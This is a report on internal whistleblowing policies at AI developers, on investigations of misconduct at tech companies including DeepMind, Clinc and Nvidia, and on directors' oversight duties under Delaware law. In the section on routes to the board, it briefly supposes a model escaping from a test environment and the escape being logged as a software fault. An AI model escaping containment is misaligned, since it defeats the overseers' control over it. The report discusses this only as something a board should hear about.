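OpenAI's 2024 policy set no deadlines. Under the 2026 version, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. But these targets appear only in the section on misconduct. If someone raises a safety concern anonymously, Compliance promises to say when its review has ended but sets no deadline for doing so.

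The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate "promptly" but sets no deadline. Google DeepMind described the fullest commitments in the 2025 survey: an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the person who reported may take the matter higher in the company or to a regulator. SB 53 requires large frontier developers in California to send that person monthly updates, regardless of company policy.

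Acknowledging a report early takes little effort and assures the reporter that somebody has read it. A deadline for the outcome is harder to justify, because an investigator may rush a complicated case to meet it. For safety concerns, the date that matters is usually the model's release, but OpenAI's deadlines run from the day of the report, however close the release is. A handler could correct for this by asking, on the first day, whether the company is about to make a decision it could not easily reverse.

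### Reports about the people who run the channel

OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to an investigator. Its policy does not name anyone to take over if the report accuses the head of Compliance or the company's chief lawyer, and AIWI found no separate process for reports about senior leaders.

Anthropic requires that at least one recipient of any report about the RSO's own conduct be a board member. Under the version of the policy that AIWI reviewed in December 2025, such reports went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, so she satisfies the rule, but she is also an executive and the chief executive's sister. Naming an independent director, such as Reed Hastings, would serve the rule's purpose better.

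The RSO can also have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong, because the same person approves model releases, interprets the RSP when its meaning is in doubt, and receives reports that somebody has broken it.

### One report, day by day

Suppose the researcher's company has promised, in its safety framework, to test whether the final version of each model can help with biological weapons. On a Monday she discovers that her team tested only an earlier version. The company plans to release the model on Friday of the following week, 11 days away. That evening she reports the missing test anonymously through the hotline.

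At OpenAI, the report goes to Compliance, which first has to classify it, and it could stall at that step. The policy lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. It also counts as misconduct any breach of the law on safe testing and any intentional breach of OpenAI's own safe testing policies. If the team made an honest mistake, a compliance officer might well choose the safety category. But SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping a promised test may break the law, and therefore count as misconduct, even if it was unintentional.

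If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, the researcher should receive an acknowledgement by Wednesday. An investigator might have the case by the end of the week and would spend the second week reading the test records and interviewing the team. Her colleagues may guess that she reported them. The policy doesn't pause the release in the meantime, so the model will be released on day 11 unless someone with authority intervenes.

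The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". If that manager was responsible for the launch, the case could stall again. The researcher should get an update by day 30, nearly three weeks after the release. OpenAI may tell its Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is, but does not have to. It may also contact some reporters 30 to 45 days after closing a case to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. The policy's examples of qualifying cases are harassment, discrimination, hostile workplaces and retaliation, and do not include a skipped safety test.

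If Compliance instead chooses the safety category, it asks specialists whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance may close the matter if it concludes that the company made a business decision with the proper people involved. It may also pass the report to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Because this less formal review could stop the model in time, and the misconduct investigation is better suited to finding out who broke the rule, a good compliance officer would start both on Tuesday morning.

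At Anthropic, the researcher's report goes through NAVEX to the RSO, or to the other executive if she prefers. The RSO may already know the test and can act the same day, because releases need the RSO's approval. If the RSO agrees with her, this is the fastest route in either company.

The RSO might not agree that the test was compulsory. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. An RSO who thinks the earlier version was similar enough could conclude that there was no breach. The RSO would also have a reason to prefer that reading, having approved the release. The RSP requires a board member to receive the researcher's report if she says the RSO approved the release knowing about the gap, but not if she complains only about her team.

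Anthropic's board hears about all reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not, in a quarterly update. If someone reports a breach just after an update, the directors might not learn of it until 12 weeks later. Anthropic promises to notify them promptly only once it has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk, so a slow investigation also delays the notice.

Either of two other rules at Anthropic could expose the skipped test months after the model's release. The company shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice that the test is missing, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. At both companies, the researcher can save time by starting her report with the release date and the exact promise she thinks the company has broken.

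### What the other companies publish

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google's Code of Conduct describes several ways for employees and its extended workforce to raise concerns, and promises them no retaliation. Meta publishes a code of conduct and a harassment policy, but the code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot obtain.

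Meta was also writing a procedure for AI risks when it answered the Institute's 2026 survey. Staff would be able to report a breach of Meta's safety framework or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, anonymously if they wished. All reports would eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients should understand the reports, but the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI, and Meta did not mention the board in its description.

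xAI has said publicly that its employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but it has not published a policy. Its answers to the 2025 survey described a thin one, which covered only violations of the law and allowed anonymous reports without any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Who receives reports | Time limits for a reply |
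| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security or the hotline | Two business days, then 30 days, for misconduct only |
| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches only | The RSO or another executive; a board member if the RSO is accused | "Promptly", with no number of days in the RSP |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Board, ethics, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party (2025 survey) | 7, 30 and 90 days (2025 survey) |
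| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned for AI risks: a governance team and two AI executives | None published |
| xAI | A short statement | Managers, legal, HR or a public authority (2025 survey) | None (2025 survey) |

Microsoft is ahead of all five in publishing yearly statistics on its whistleblowing system. The Future of Life Institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a company that does so.

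### How outsiders graded the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of them from the EU Directive, the ISO 37002 standard and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and added some on AI. The scores in its July 2026 index use evidence up to June 3. The table shows how they changed from the previous round, in winter 2025.

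| Criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels and coverage | 7 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 7 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 6 |
| Investigation | 1 → 3 | 2 → 6 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 → 10 | 7 → 6 | 9 → 9 | 0 → 8 |
| Overall average | 4.7 → 5.7 | 4.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.6 | 2.2 → 4.7 |

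xAI stayed at 1.0. Some of the changes follow clearly from what the companies did between the two rounds. OpenAI went from 0 to 10 for prompt acknowledgement after it introduced its deadlines, and Anthropic made the same jump for accessibility after it published its RSP policy. Nearly everyone scored zero for oversight of the system, which includes measuring whether the channel works and having an outsider audit it.

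Other scores are harder to explain. OpenAI fell from 10 to 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its new policy describes it. Anthropic fell from 7 to 0 for having a separate channel for reports about executives, despite the RSP's rule on reports about the RSO. Google scored 0 for prompt acknowledgement in both rounds, even though it told the Institute in 2025 that it replied within seven days. Because scores on single criteria can be wrong by this much, the 0.3-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little.

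The Institute also gives no points where it has no information, and it counts survey answers as evidence. Meta's score for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8 after it answered the survey and described a procedure that it had not finished writing. Google ranks second overall largely because of answers that outsiders cannot compare with the policy. A Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems put Google among the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

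AIWI reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with a group of lawyers and scholars and sent the company 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical. On January 27, 2026, it judged that the new policy had largely or partly met eight of them, including three of the critical ones. It approved of the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new policy.

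In the same preliminary review, AIWI found that the policy still offered no way to appeal an outcome. It also did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates to reporters or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may provide both in practice, but staff cannot tell from the policy.

AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which began in July 2025, asks companies to publish whatever internal reporting policy they have (Level 1) and, ideally, evidence of how well it works (Level 2). *Call on AI Companies* reported that five of the six companies the campaign followed published no policy when it began. By December 2025 the number had fallen to four. AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets. It also argues, based on interviews and an anonymous survey whose size it does not give, that many AI employees do not know or trust their own company's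 system. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its policy without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic published it in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 began to require an internal channel, so the law may have influenced the decision. But SB 53 does not require companies to publish their policies, so Anthropic could have kept its own private, as Google and Meta have.

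### Whose side the handlers are on

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially company lawyers. Those lawyers represent the company and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. AIWI adds that OpenAI does not rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report. Such a claim could keep useful evidence from an employee who later sues for retaliation. The Center's leader, Stephen Kohn, represents whistleblowers who go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has a professional interest in external reports, but he describes the lawyers' duty correctly. AIWI's milder advice is to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report.

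OpenAI answered part of this criticism in 2026 by having Compliance, instead of Legal, coordinate the reports. Compliance officers do not owe the company the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. But they are still employees, and the policy does not specify whom the head of Compliance reports to or who can dismiss that person.

The companies argue that outsiders would often get safety concerns wrong. OpenAI calls evaluating them a "high context endeavor". For example, a team may have skipped a test because a better one had replaced it. A colleague could confirm that in five minutes, while an outside lawyer might need a month. Colleagues can also run the missing test that afternoon. Secrecy is another reason to keep reports inside. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it said that revealing trade secrets was still forbidden except in disclosures the law protects, and it cited national security.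 The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections.

The people who understand a skipped test best are often those who skipped it or approved the release. A company can let these specialists explain the test while someone outside their chain of command decides whether to close the report. OpenAI's written policy comes close to this, since Compliance manages the review and consults specialists. However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) could not tell whether those specialists come from inside or outside the company, and the policy does not bar Compliance from consulting people who worked on the model. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer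 (RSO) both supplies the expertise and makes the decision, and the company relies on an alternative recipient for reports about the RSO. A start-up with 40 employees cannot afford a compliance department, but it can name an independent director as a second recipient and let that director consult an engineer who did not work on the model.

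## Investigating complaints about colleagues, managers and founders

Complaints of harassment or theft usually involve a dispute about what happened, whereas disputes over skipped safety tests are often about technical judgement. The two people who know best may give opposite accounts. The company has to establish the facts without retaliating against the complainant or punishing the accused for something they may not have done. Official guidance in Britain and the United States sets out mostly the same steps for doing this, but several AI companies appear to have skipped some of them, especially when the accused was a founder or a senior researcher.

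### Before the first interview

When an engineer reports her team lead for commenting on her body and removing her from a project, HR should first check for conflicts of interest. Anyone who works for the team lead, hired him, helped decide to remove her or may have to give evidence should not investigate the complaint. These conflicts can rule out everyone at a company of 40 people.

HR staff can handle most complaints between colleagues. They know the company and can start the same day, but they may hesitate to make findings against an executive who sets their pay. An in-house lawyer knows the law better, but the company is her client and she may already be preparing its defence against the same complainant. An outside law firm or specialist costs more and needs time to learn people's roles at the company. In California, outside investigators must be lawyers or licensed private investigators.

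An investigation by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. A chief executive who hires the firm, decides what it may examine and receives its report can limit an investigation into their own conduct almost as much as if their own staff ran it. When the complaint is about a founder, directors without close ties to the founder should hire the firm, set its questions and read the report first.

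The company may also have to keep the two people apart while it investigates. Moving the complainant is often easiest, but it can punish her for reporting. In 1999 guidance that is no longer in force, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned that transferring a complainant against her will could be unlawful retaliation. It suggested changing schedules, moving the accused or putting him on paid leave. In Britain, the advisory body Acas asks employers to keep any paid suspension short and to make clear that it is not disciplinary. The engineer's company could give her a different supervisor and put her back on the project, while the team lead carries on with the rest of his job.

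Before anyone tells the team lead about the complaint, the company should copy the relevant messages, calendars and project records and switch off automatic deletion. This matters more with executives, who have access to more of the company's data. According to Ars Technica's *AI startup sues ex-CEO, saying he took 41GB of email* (2026), Hayden AI alleges that its former chief executive, Chris Carson, forged board signatures and took a large amount of proprietary information in the days before his removal in September 2024. Carson has since founded a rival company, so Hayden AI also has a commercial interest in the lawsuit.

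### Interviews and findings

The investigator usually interviews the complainant first, then the witnesses, then the accused. The accused needs to hear each allegation in enough detail to answer it, and must be able to name witnesses and hand over their own messages. The accused's answers often raise new questions for the complainant. The investigator can promise both parties discretion but not complete secrecy, because putting an allegation to the accused reveals it.

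An investigator can reach a finding on an engineer's complaint about her team lead even if nobody else attended their meetings. California's Civil Rights Department advises employers to decide whether the misconduct more likely than not took place, a much lower standard than criminal courts use. To judge whom to believe, the investigator can consider motives to lie, how plausible and consistent each account is, and any evidence that supports it. The engineer may have texted a friend about one of the meetings afterward. Project records may show that the team lead removed her from the project two days after she objected, or that he had planned the change a month earlier.

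If the evidence is evenly balanced, the allegation is not substantiated. That does not mean the engineer lied, and the company should not treat her as if she had.

Acas recommends that, where practicable, one person investigate a misconduct case and another hold the disciplinary hearing. Someone who has spent weeks gathering evidence against a colleague may have stopped doubting it. Whoever decides on the sanction should check what the company did the last time somebody behaved the same way. A junior employee and a famous researcher should receive the same sanction for the same behaviour. Both the complainant and the accused should be able to appeal to somebody who has had no part in the case.

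American companies can dismiss at-will staff without any of these steps. A company has more reason to follow them if it has promised to dismiss someone only for good cause, as companies sometimes do in contracts with senior staff. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), which concerned an executive whom two employees had accused of sexual harassment, the California Supreme Court held that an employer that has made such a promise need not prove that the misconduct happened. But it must have reached its conclusion in good faith and on substantial evidence, after an appropriate investigation in which the accused learned of the allegations and could respond.

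### What each side learns, and legal privilege

The accused normally learns the findings and the sanction, since he could not appeal otherwise. The complainant may hear only that the company has taken appropriate action. Employers have some good reasons for saying so little, including the privacy of witnesses and the accused, and the risk that the accused might sue for defamation. But the engineer needs to know which of her allegations the investigator substantiated, whether she will have to work with the team lead again, and whom to call if his behaviour continues. HR can tell her all of this without giving her the investigation file.

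Legal privilege can keep much of the investigation file from an engineer who complained, even if she sues. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it can cover what employees at any level tell their company's lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, so the engineer cannot waive it, even for her own interview. Careful lawyers therefore begin each interview by telling the employee that they represent the company, not the employee.

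Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the engineer can still tell a court what her team lead said to her, and the court can order the company to produce his original messages. But she may never see the lawyer's interview notes, report, or opinion about who was telling the truth.

A company can lose this protection if it defends itself in court by arguing that it investigated properly, because a judge may then order it to disclose the investigation. Some companies therefore ask one person for a factual report that the company is prepared to disclose, and a separate lawyer for confidential advice on how to respond. This separation is also better for the complainant. A company can also publish a summary of the investigation, as OpenAI did after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal.

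### Seven disputes

The table compares six cases at AI developers and start-ups with a recent one at Nvidia, a much larger company that makes most AI chips. The people involved dispute many of the allegations.

| Company | Main allegation | Who decided | How long it took | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A senior researcher sexually assaulted a colleague | The company, after an investigation and an appeal | Nine months, December 2019 to September 2020 | It investigated thoroughly and dismissed him without severance |
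| Clinc | The chief executive sexually harassed staff and clients | The board ordered an outside investigation; he resigned | About two months, December 2019 to February 2020 | He admitted drinking too much with staff and said many claims were false |
| DataRobot | Executives treated women unfairly and made sexist comments | The board removed the chief executive; the company later fired other executives | Complaints came months after the chief executive left in March 2021 | The chair said the board had hoped to make the company more welcoming to women |
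| Thinking Machines Lab | A co-founder hid a relationship with a junior colleague and performed poorly | The chief executive | About half a year from first suspicion to dismissal in January 2026 | He says the company fired him because he was leaving |
| OpenAI | A vice president discriminated against a male colleague | OpenAI, after an internal investigation | Not disclosed; dismissal in January 2026 | She calls the claim "absolutely false" |
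| Foundation | The chief executive misused company money; he accuses a co-founder of embezzlement or fraud | The chief executive, who is the only director | Dismissal on November 25, 2026; lawsuit a week later | Each denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia | The chief executive had an affair with a suspected foreign agent and another with an executive | The board | About a year from the first internal questions to his resignation in November 2026 | He admitted the first affair and apologised |

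### Nine months at DeepMind

The complainant at DeepMind, whom the Financial Times called Julia, said that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her twice and sent her messages threatening suicide. Kahn (2022) recounts the newspaper's findings and adds the company's responses in *Former DeepMind employees say A.I. company mishandled serious sexual assault complaints*. Julia filed her complaint in December 2019, and DeepMind finished its first investigation in May 2020. She appealed, and the company resolved the complaint in July and dismissed the researcher in September.

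Julia told the Financial Times that the researcher faced no restrictions until his dismissal and kept contacting her during the investigation. DeepMind replied that it had told him in September 2019 not to contact her again. If that date is correct, the company knew of a problem three months before her formal complaint. A no-contact order needs someone to check that the accused obeys it.

DeepMind also restricted Julia. For her own safety, she was not allowed to enter the building where the researcher worked. She was also not allowed to tell anyone about her complaint, including her manager, who repeatedly pressed her to attend meetings in that building. HR could have, without giving a reason, told the manager to hold meetings with Julia elsewhere.

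The delay may also have deprived her of a legal remedy. At the time, British employees had three months less one day from the last incident to take a case to an employment tribunal. After that they would have to sue in the ordinary courts, where the loser pays both sides' costs. Julia and Matt Whaley, a Unite the Union official who had advised her, suggested that DeepMind and its parent, Alphabet, might be delaying on purpose. DeepMind denied it. Slow investigations have many innocent causes, and the dates alone don't show whether this delay was deliberate. But employees who wait for the result of an internal investigation can miss the deadline even if nobody intended the delay, so the investigator should tell them about it at the first meeting.

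Julia asked DeepMind to resolve grievances within two weeks and never to take more than two months. Two weeks is too short for a disputed case with several witnesses and an appeal, but two months is more realistic. In 2025 DeepMind described a 90-day target, which is about a third of the time between Julia's complaint and the researcher's dismissal.

Whaley said he had advised five DeepMind employees on complaints of sexual harassment since 2018, and that they felt the company valued the accused's technical skills above their own safety. He was trying to organise technology workers, so he had an interest in the dispute, and non-disclosure agreements prevented him from giving details that others could check. DeepMind said it had improved its training for investigators and its support for complainants after May 2020. According to Kahn, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman left in 2019 after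 an independent investigation into allegations that he had bullied and harassed staff. Suleyman later apologised for being too demanding.

### Founders and the people who work for them

Clinc, a chatbot company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, moved much faster. Two employees filed complaints against its chief executive, Jason Mars, in December 2019. *Clinc CEO Jason Mars Resigns After Investigation of 'Inappropriate Behavior' Complaints* (2020) reports that the board ordered an outside investigation, which took five weeks, and that Mars resigned as soon as it ended.

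But people had kept quiet for years before that. The Verge's *Sex, bots, and audiotape*, published three days after Mars left, drew on interviews with 13 current and former workers, who described lewd comments, groping and verbal abuse. One woman said Mars had put his hand up the back of her shirt on a business trip. She did not report it because he was the chief executive and his wife, Lingjia Tang, was the chief operating officer. A doctoral student whom Mars supervised at the University of Michigan took a complaint to the university in 2017 but did not file it officially for fear Mars would find out. The university told The Verge that a full investigation is difficult when it does not know who made the claim.

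After Brian Rider, a Clinc vice president, and one other person filed the two complaints, the company put them both on compulsory paid leave. Mars was still chief executive at the time. Colleagues who saw this could easily have concluded that complaining was unsafe, although some complainants want paid leave and the board later said that Mars had not retaliated against anyone. After Mars resigned, his wife, Tang, became one of two interim leaders, so anyone who had given evidence against him now worked for her.

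The board released very few of the investigator's findings. A Clinc spokesperson said that some of the alleged events "did not happen as claimed" and that other behaviour had been "a distraction". She did not say which allegations fell into which group, and the company would not comment on 17 specific allegations that The Verge put to it. In his resignation email, Mars said the allegations were "rife with embellishments and fabrications" but admitted that he had drunk too much with employees.

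A short published summary of the findings might have helped Mars as well as his accusers. Without one, outsiders had to rely on his email and the press. His university department called on him to take leave "until a full account of his behavior can be known", according to ClickOnDetroit's *Former Clinc CEO Jason Mars placed on leave by University of Michigan* (2020). The university's School of Information suspended its recruiting relationship with Clinc, citing what he had admitted in the email.

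The dispute at Foundation, a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots, shows how little an internal complaint can achieve when the accused is the only board member. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, authorised a $4.6 million loan from the company to himself to buy a house. He was the sole director at the time. His co-founder Michael LeBlanc says he raised concerns with the board about the loan and about missed wages. *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pathak is still the only director and owns most of the shares. LeBlanc's complaint about the loan would therefore have gone to Pathak himself.

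LeBlanc also asked the company's in-house lawyer for the loan documents. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on November 25, 2026, in a letter that accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no particular incident. LeBlanc denies the accusation and sued on December 2, alleging retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. Five days after the dismissal, Foundation fired the four employees who reported to him. Pathak said the company was moving their work to San Francisco.

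Pathak told staff in an email that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation", according to Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup*. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* reports that he also told a staff meeting he had invested his own money and took only a nominal salary. No court has ruled on either man's claims, and an investigation might support Pathak on some of them. But a person cannot answer an accusation of fraud that doesn't identify a transaction, and Foundation has no one senior to Pathak who could hear an appeal.

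HR could not have provided the missing independent oversight. In a text message among the court documents, Foundation's former head of people told another dismissed executive that his severance still needed Pathak's approval. The investors whom Pathak is asking for money have the most leverage now. They could refuse to invest until he accepts an independent director and an outside review of the loan and of LeBlanc's dismissal.

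When directors hear that a company has a sexist culture, they need to find out who did what, because the managers responsible may stay on after the chief executive is replaced. In March 2021, the board of the software company DataRobot pushed out its chief executive, Jeremy Achin, partly because he had feuded with his sales teams and resisted a stock-market listing. The Information's *DataRobot, a $6 Billion AI Startup, Fired Executives After Complaints About Sexist Culture* reports that directors had also heard about misogyny under his leadership, and that the chair, Chris Lynch, said they had hoped a change would make the company more welcoming to women. That summer, several female managers complained about other male executives, at least two of whom had reported to Achin. They alleged that these men favoured male staff for promotion and threatened to fire the women if they complained to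 colleagues.

### Boards that wait for the news

Clinc's board began investigating after two formal complaints and before any article appeared, although reporters were asking questions during the investigation. Nvidia's directors waited longer. Colleagues had been questioning the chief executive, Jensen Huang, since late 2025 about his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman, and he had denied an affair. In late October 2026, news reports linked him to the woman, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Business Standard's *Broken and shattered* describes a board full of Huang's friends, business partners and longtime investors, who were reluctant even to comment.

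On November 6, the Financial Times reported that the relationship had been romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Huang's house, where Huang confessed. Most directors still did not want to take a public position, but Teter told them they had to act. His client was the company, not its chief executive, so he had a reason to confront his boss when the directors would not.

The board announced an investigation that weekend and expressed confidence in [CEO]. The following Tuesday, its independent directors hired a law firm to lead it, according to [source]. A day later, [news outlet] reported that [CEO] had also had a relationship with a vice president at [company]. The directors met that night and forced [CEO] to resign.

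Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had called for his return the day before and that the board had consulted senior officials. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no sign that Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in his return. The law firm was still investigating.

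The board removed Huang a day after hiring the investigators and brought him back before they had finished. Since he had already admitted the first affair, the directors did not need a law firm to establish it. But they could not learn from the government's assurance about national security whether he had misused his authority over a subordinate or broken company policy. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* describes the continuing investigation as one into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee, which should let staff raise future complaints without going through the chief executive.

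### Fairness to the accused

An accused person can lose their job, unvested shares and reputation before anyone has tested the evidence. This risk is greatest when the person judging them is also their opponent in another dispute.

Mira Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, dismissed her co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, in January 2026. IBTimes Singapore, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, says that Murati had suspected since the previous summer that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague. Zoph denied it at first, but he and the colleague admitted it some weeks later. She did not report to him directly and left the company soon afterwards. Murati had also raised concerns about his reliability and performance. Earlier in January, Zoph and two colleagues had challenged her over the company's direction and pressed for him to have more authority.

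Zoph says the company dismissed him only after learning he was leaving, and never cited performance or unethical conduct as a reason. He and the woman both returned to OpenAI. A company can reasonably require senior staff to disclose relationships with junior colleagues, and falsely denying one can itself be misconduct. It can also dismiss an executive for poor work or for challenging the chief executive, but it should tell him which of these reasons it is acting on. If a director with no part in the power struggle had given Zoph the reasons in writing and heard his answer, both sides would at least have a record of what the company told him.

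OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in the same month. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and the company investigated internally. LatestLY's *OpenAI Fires Ryan Beiermeister, Vice President of Product Policy Amid Internal Dispute* reports that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. She denies discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI says her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

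Beiermeister's safety concerns about adult mode may have been right, and she may still have discriminated against a colleague. The man who accused her was entitled to an investigation, like any other complainant. But a complaint against an internal critic can give executives a convenient reason to remove her. OpenAI has not described what she allegedly did, which may protect the colleague's privacy. It could still disclose, without identifying him, whether he complained before or after she objected to adult mode, and whether the investigators worked for anyone who wanted the feature released.

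The same uncertainty surrounds the dismissal of Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer at the robotics company Figure AI. He sued on November 21, 2025 (DigiconAsia, *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots*, 2025), alleging that Figure fired him for warning that its robots were dangerous. A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false (Kalil, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). Performance reviews from before his first warning would be much better evidence for either side than anything that Figure or Gruendel wrote after the dispute began.

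## How a report reaches directors and what they must do

Managers, HR and compliance staff can settle most reports without the board. Directors need to hear about a report when it accuses someone only they can dismiss, when the harm could be very large, or when managers have received it and done nothing. But a report reaches the board only if a rule requires someone to send it, or if an executive or the employee who made it chooses to.

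### Five routes to the board

The most dependable way to get reports to directors is a rule that certain matters always go to them. A company might list any allegation against a senior executive, suspected fraud above a set sum, breach of its safety framework, or escape by a model from a test environment. The person who classifies a report can still keep it from directors, even without hiding anything, by putting it in the wrong category. An HR officer might file a founder's harassment under "personality clash", or an engineer might log an escape as a software fault. Internal auditors can catch some of these cases by rereading a sample of closed files.

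Many companies let management decide which reports reach the board, as OpenAI does with misconduct reports. This spares directors many minor complaints. It also lets an executive stop a report without being dishonest, because someone who has decided that a risk is small will naturally see no need to tell the board.

A direct line to a committee avoids that problem. The hotline can copy serious reports to the committee's chair, or the head of compliance can meet the committee without other executives. This fails if the wrong people sit on the committee. Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when the company set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), so an employee who objected to one of his decisions would have been appealing partly to him. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later made the committee independent, under Zico Kolter and without Altman.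 The committee may still be short of time. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time members oversee the company.

Regular summaries, such as the quarterly ones that California's SB 53 requires, reach directors even when nobody thinks a particular report is urgent. But they can arrive too late or contain too little detail. A busy board might be satisfied with "fourteen reports, eleven closed" without learning what any of the reports alleged. Directors should ask for the date and subject of each serious report, the rank of the person accused, and any imminent decision that would make the report irrelevant. They should also ask which complaints the count leaves out, since an email to a vice president may never enter the system.

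Finally, an employee can approach one director informally. This is quick and needs no form, but it depends on whom she knows, and the director may forward her message to the chief executive. Even a director who encourages her privately cannot authorise anything on the board's behalf. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had worked on commitments between AI companies in discussion with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported the work, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

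### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe a duty of oversight, which grew out of the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that informs it about breaches of the law.

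In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule that directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. The second ground covers directors who see a warning sign, or "red flag", and knowingly do nothing.

This is very hard to prove. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) quotes the courts' standard, "a sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight, and explains why carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for negligence, but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty. A director who reads a report, misjudges it and does too little will therefore probably not have to pay damages.

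The procedure also favours directors. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and none to the employee who reported the problem. Before shareholders can question witnesses, they usually have to show in detail why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Their best evidence is often the board's minutes, which they can ask to inspect. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, although managers had received repeated warnings about the company's plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the company's business and the board had no system for hearing about it.

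By the same reasoning, the board of a company that builds potentially dangerous models should have its own source of information about their safety. Akin Gump, writing mainly for companies that use AI, thinks even well-governed ones may lack the minimum system, because the technology is new and no regulation specifies how much is enough.

Directors' duty of oversight is weakest for the kind of report specific to AI companies. Delaware courts apply the duty mainly to breaches of the law, and in *Citigroup* (2009) they refused to hold directors liable for missing the signs of a bad business risk. A researcher who says that two days of biological-weapons testing is too little, when no rule requires more, may be describing a lawful business decision. Evidence that the company broke a promise in its safety framework, which SB 53 can make unlawful, would be a much more conventional red flag.

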